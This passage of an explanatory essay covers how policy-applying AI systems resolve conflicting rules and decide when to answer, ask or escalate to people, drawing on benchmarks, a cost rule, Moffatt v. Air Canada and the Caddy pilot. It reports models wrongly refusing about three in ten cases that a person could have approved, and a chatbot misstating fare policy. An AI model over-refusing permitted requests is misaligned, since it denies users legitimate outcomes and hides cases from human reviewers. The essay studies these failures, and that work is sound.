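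People may disagree about whether two rules conflict. Article 6 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data, and Article 9 sets conditions for sensitive data such as health records. *ContextLens* treats Article 9 as a special rule that overrides Article 6, but acknowledges that some scholars think an organisation must satisfy both. If they are right, a system that always chose the more specific article would skip a legal requirement. The dates and ranks of the two articles cannot settle this disagreement.

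Some tests of conflict handling reward a system just for reporting a conflict. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo dates an event 28 October, and a website notice reschedules it to 29 October. An answer earns credit if it reports the contradiction, although most people would use the rescheduled date. In *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), the correct decision in all 150 conflict cases is "needs review", so a system could get every one right by always giving that answer. Such tests can't show whether a system recognises when a known order of priority already settles a conflict.

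### Who pays when the texts differ: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

An organisation's internal rules about which text takes priority may not protect it if a customer relies on the wrong one. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an airline whose chatbot contradicted its own web page. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel.

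Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduced fare. One of its representatives later pointed to the linked page and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

The tribunal rejected this argument and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

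Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have retrieved an old page, followed an outdated script or generated the answer without any source, so the case is not evidence that retrieval failed. The tribunal didn't need to know the cause to decide who should pay, though engineers would need to know it to fix the chatbot. If the marketplace's assistant told a seller that tubing with 45 days left was acceptable, and the seller bought stock on that advice, the marketplace could face a similar claim even though its published policy had the correct limit.

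## Choosing whether to answer, ask or escalate

After searching its guidance, a system can decide the case, search again, ask the user for a missing fact, or pass the case to a person with authority to decide it (*escalation*). Searching again can find a rule the system doesn't know, and asking can supply a missing fact, but neither will settle a dispute over what a rule means. Escalating every case prevents the system from making wrong decisions itself, but saves people no work.

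### Whether the retrieved text is enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to tell whether retrieved text can answer a question. It calls the text *sufficient* if it supports a definite and plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

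A system can check whether the supplied text is sufficient to answer a question without knowing the correct answer, so it can run this test on every new case. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It rated the supplied text insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts.

When the text was insufficient to answer a question, the leading models of 2024 often answered wrongly instead of declining. But they also answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, so a system that always declined would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Their questions were about general knowledge. A model is much less likely to guess a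 marketplace's private rule about pump parts, so the sufficiency rating should probably count for more there.

The definition of sufficient text deliberately includes text that can be wrong. For example, the marketplace's withdrawn expiry limit is sufficient to approve a listing that the current limit bans. The system therefore also has to check that the text is in force and that no definition or exception is missing. If either check fails, it should search again before it asks or escalates.

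### A fixed order of checks

A benchmark from October 2026 gives a precise order for the remaining choices. In the test that Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, describe, a model receives a policy, a list of software tools, notes on the session and a customer's request. It must choose one of seven actions. A program works out the correct one by going through these questions and stopping at the first "yes":

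1. Does the policy prohibit the request, with no possibility of human approval? *Refuse.*
2. Can only an authorised person permit it, or does the policy require human review? *Escalate.*
3. Is a necessary fact missing that only the customer can supply? *Ask for it.*
4. Would the action have an effect that needs the customer's consent, which the customer hasn't given? *Ask for confirmation.*
5. Does the request need two or more tools? *Use them.*
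6. Does it need exactly one tool? *Use it.*
7. Does the available text answer the request? *Answer.*

Suppose sellers send requests to the marketplace's assistant. The policy team can exempt pharmacies from the ban on parts. Medical listings carry a fee.

| Request | Deciding condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A private seller lists tubing that fits only a prescription pump | The FAQ bans it and nobody can make an exception | Refuse |
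| A pharmacy lists the same tubing | Only the policy team can exempt it | Escalate |
| A private seller lists pump tubing without saying what else it fits | Only the seller knows | Ask the seller |
| A seller lists tubing that also fits aquariums | The seller has not accepted the fee | Ask for confirmation |
| A pharmacy asks whether its exemption and its pump's registration are both current | The answers are in two databases | Use two tools |
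| A seller asks whether a named pump needs a prescription | The answer is in a device register | Use one tool |
| A seller asks whether the ban covers aquarium tubing | The FAQ answers this | Answer |

The order works less well if a missing fact determines whether a person needs to be involved. If the pharmacy hasn't said what its tubing fits, escalating first gives the policy team an incomplete file. The tubing might also fit aquariums, in which case it needs no exemption, so the marketplace should first ask what it fits. The benchmark avoids this problem because its hidden facts determine in advance whether a request needs approval.

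The pump's padded carrying case is also hard to handle with the seven questions, because none of them is about disputed meanings. The marketplace would need a rule that sends disputes over the word "part" to a person, and the second question would then cover the carrying case.

### How well a model chose the action

Han and colleagues first tried to use real statutes and company policies, and had two commercial models independently label the correct action. The models agreed poorly, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.40. The researchers then built cases from hidden facts instead, such as whether a request needs human review. Other models wrote a policy and a request for each case without being given the correct action, and further models checked that the text conveyed the facts.

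The resulting 300 cases include 30 pairs in which changing one condition changes the correct action. In one pair, a customer asks about the progress of an insurance claim. The model should answer if the session notes contain the current status and look it up otherwise.

The researchers tested a 27-billion-parameter model trained for Korean businesses. On the kinds of policy it had trained on, it was right about 94% of the time whether or not it reasoned before choosing. On the new policies, reasoning raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 88.0%. The share of pairs in which it got both cases right rose from 36.7% to 80.0%.

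Reasoning is slow, so one option is to use it only when the model's confidence is low. In one test, this gave 85.7% accuracy with reasoning on half the cases. Reasoning on every case was more accurate because the model was often confident but wrong about unfamiliar policies.

Without reasoning, the model was particularly weak at escalation. Three versions with different additional training escalated only 41% to 56% of the 39 cases that called for it. They refused at least 95% of the cases that called for refusal, but about three in ten of their refusals were wrong. They were probably refusing many requests that a person could have approved. A pharmacy with a good case for an exemption would then be refused, and the policy team would never see its request.

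These results come from one model and invented policies. Performance on a real company's documents could be quite different.

### When a human decision is worth its cost

The fixed order has no place for degrees of doubt. A system may conclude that a listing breaks the rules but have a one-in-five chance of being wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, weigh that chance against the cost of asking a person. If *p* is the probability that the system's decision is correct, it should escalate when:

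(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of a human decision

This is the same as escalating when *p* is below 1 − (cost of a human decision / cost of an error). If an error costs $50 and a human decision costs $5, the threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 90%. At 80% confidence, acting has an expected cost of 0.20 × $50 = $10, which is more than the $5 for a human decision, so the system should escalate. At 95%, the expected cost is only $2.50, so the system should decide by itself.

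The formula assumes that the human reviewer is always right. If reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, each escalation costs $5 plus an expected $2 in errors, and the threshold falls to 86%. The two kinds of error can also have different costs. If wrongly allowing a listing costs $200 and wrongly removing one costs $20, the system needs 97.5% confidence to allow a listing but only 75% to remove it.

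Some of the burden falls on users, and an organisation can easily overlook it. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports research by the charity Citizens Advice on people who had to deal with essential services without access to a human adviser. Of these people, 44% experienced delays and 14% gave up.

The rule also depends on an accurate *p*. If a system is 8 points overconfident, it will act when its confidence is 90% but its accuracy is only 82%. The expected cost of acting is then $9, almost twice the cost of escalating.

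### How far models departed from the cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four kinds of recorded human decision: whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a person preferred. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually included evidence of how reliable a prediction would be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

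The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column below shows the cost ratio at which that threshold would be optimal.

| Model | Escalates half the time at | Implied cost of an error, in human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
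| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | – |

A figure over 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the model is certain to be right. The prompt in this test didn't mention costs, so these figures reflect the models' default habits, and whether those habits are mistakes depends on the costs. With costs of $50 and $5, GPT-5-nano's habit would be about right, but GPT-5-mini would act on many cases it should escalate. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

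The researchers estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the reliability evidence and observing how often the model escalated. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high across conditions.

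The next table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for escalating to a human. At that ratio, a model should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
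| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy given in the prompt to calculate the expected cost, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including those on film preferences, which were not in its training. But it had not learned to tell when it was likely to be wrong. Without the reliability evidence, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the same four-to-one cost ratio.

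An organisation therefore has to supply that figure from its own records. If reviewers agreed with 176 of the marketplace system's last 200 decisions on pump accessories, 88% is a better estimate than the model's stated confidence. If the threshold is 90%, these listings should go to a person. The agreement rate can still mislead if the reviewers and the system are both missing the same text, as happened in the Öcalan case.

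### When there is no correct answer to be confident about

The cost rule assumes that each decision is either right or wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested six models on moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. The models escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and evidence about their accuracy barely changed this. The researchers consider the caution appropriate because the dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. But the models may have escalated just because people could die, so the result doesn't show that they would detect a dispute about the word "part".

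Suppose six of ten moderators would remove the carrying case and four would allow it. A system could be 60% confident that a moderator picked at random would remove it, but that doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the policy bans it. If the policy really doesn't settle the question yet, somebody has to decide it.

If the test for contested meaning shows that competent moderators still disagree, the system should send the case to the policy manager, who has the authority to decide. Sending it to the next free moderator would only replace the system's choice with one of the ten opinions.

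The marketplace could also let the system act on its prediction of what the policy manager would decide if it is confident enough. The cost rule applies again, because the prediction can be wrong. But the system needs the marketplace's permission to act on a prediction, and being 99% sure of the manager's view rather than 60% sure doesn't give it that permission.

### Caddy: answers that a supervisor approves

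Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a pilot at six local Citizens Advice offices in which an assistant called Caddy sent every answer to a supervisor first. When an adviser asked about a client's problem, Caddy searched GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance and drafted an answer with links. The supervisor approved or rejected the draft and could add comments. The adviser then explained the approved answer to the client, who never dealt with Caddy directly.

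The UK government's *Caddy* summarises the first results of a randomised controlled trial of Caddy, its customer service AI assistant. Supervisors passed on 80% of the answers without revision, and an answer took about four minutes to write and check. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

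These are good signs, but they come from supervisors' approval and advisers' own reports, neither of which measures whether the advice was correct. A busy supervisor might approve a plausible draft that left out an exception.

The team traced the other 20% of answers to two main causes. Two websites did not cover some specialised questions about welfare and debt, a rule-knowledge gap that more sources could close. Other questions were vague or incomplete, so Caddy often lacked facts about the client. The team planned to add sources and have Caddy ask follow-up questions. Follow-up questions also seem to have helped the builders in τ^τ-Bench.

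Waiting for supervisors became a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. The cost rule suggests this is reasonable when the average cost of skipping a check is less than the cost of the check. If one draft in five contains a $50 error and a check costs $5, skipping the check costs $10 on average, so supervisors should check every draft. But if the team can identify a group of answers that are right 98% of the time, skipping the check for that group costs only $1 on average. The team planned to create such a group by building a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without review.

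Approval can matter even when the draft is right. *Building Caddy* (2025), a question-and-answer page from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO), discusses the accreditation that UK organisations need to give immigration advice. Caddy fits those requirements because a supervisor in the accredited organisation approves each answer. Greater accuracy alone would not allow Caddy to take over the supervisor's role.

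Caddy has since spread to more than 40 offices. *Building better frontline services*, a government page archived in July 2026, reports that it has a 90% approval rating among advisers and sends answers for human checks "when needed". That phrase suggests that supervisors may no longer check every answer.

The government's chatbot for the public, GOV.UK Chat, answers users directly. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. If every answer were equally reliable, the cost rule would justify answering directly only where a wrong answer costs no more than ten times as much as a human decision. That may hold for a question about office opening hours, but probably not for one about the deadline for appealing against the loss of a benefit.

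### Returning a ruling to the store

The cost rule treats each case separately, so it leaves out one of the main benefits of escalation, which is that one ruling can settle many cases. Suppose sellers list 40 carrying cases a month and each listing costs $5 for a moderator to decide, for a total of $200. If a ruling from the policy manager costs $60 and covers them all, the marketplace recovers the cost within two weeks. This works only if the ruling is added to the collection the system searches. Otherwise the system escalates the next listing too, or guesses.

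Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, point out that when a person corrects an AI system's draft, the reason often survives only in a chat thread or somebody's memory. They propose a standard record of each correction, with the exact change, the reason and tags for finding it later. The protocol also records when a system deliberately declines to decide, so that nobody mistakes this for a crash or a timeout. The proposal comes from a consultancy, and the paper does not test whether such records improve later decisions.

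For the carrying case, the entry might be:

```
QUESTION    Is a case made for a banned pump a "part"?
RULING      No. Allow the listing.
REASON      The pump works without it, and the ban is meant to
            stop untrained people assembling medical devices.
SCOPE       Cases, pouches and clips. Does not cover anything
            with electronics or cooling.
AUTHOR      Policy manager, medical products
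DATE        In force from 3 December 2026
REPLACES    Nothing
```

The author's role shows whether the ruling binds moderators or records only one person's view. The date lets the system choose the right version if the marketplace later changes the ruling. The scope keeps the system from using the entry to decide the case with a built-in cooling pack, which should still go to the policy manager. The reason helps people apply the ruling to a product that the scope doesn't mention, such as a belt.

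This ruling settles a general question, so it belongs in the FAQ. If a ruling depends on unusual details of one listing, the marketplace should store it as a past ruling, along with those details. Before publishing either kind, the marketplace can rerun the original listing and a few similar ones. The carrying case should now pass, and the cooling pack should still be escalated.

A reviewer's guess can become policy. For example, a moderator at the end of a shift might allow a cooling case without much thought, and the system might store the decision and follow it 200 times. The library would then appear to hold 201 consistent decisions, but 200 of them would be copies of the first.

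The marketplace can limit this by marking frontline decisions as provisional and not counting the system's own decisions as precedents. Only someone with authority over the policy should be able to turn a provisional decision into an FAQ entry. These limits matter most for new kinds of product. CaseLaw, for example, sends a post to a person if no stored case is close enough, so the first reviewer's answer may be the only precedent when the next such post arrives.

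Rulings can also contradict each other as they accumulate. For example, one manager might allow carrying cases because the pump works without them, and six months later another might ban waterproof pouches because they are useless without the pump. Both rulings are reasonable, but a seller of waterproof carrying cases could get either result, depending on which ruling the search ranks first.

Before adding a ruling, someone should search for earlier ones on the same section of the policy and check whether their reasons are compatible. If they are not, the policy manager has to withdraw one ruling or define where each applies. When a section has several rulings, the manager can rewrite the section and retire the rulings that the new text replaces.
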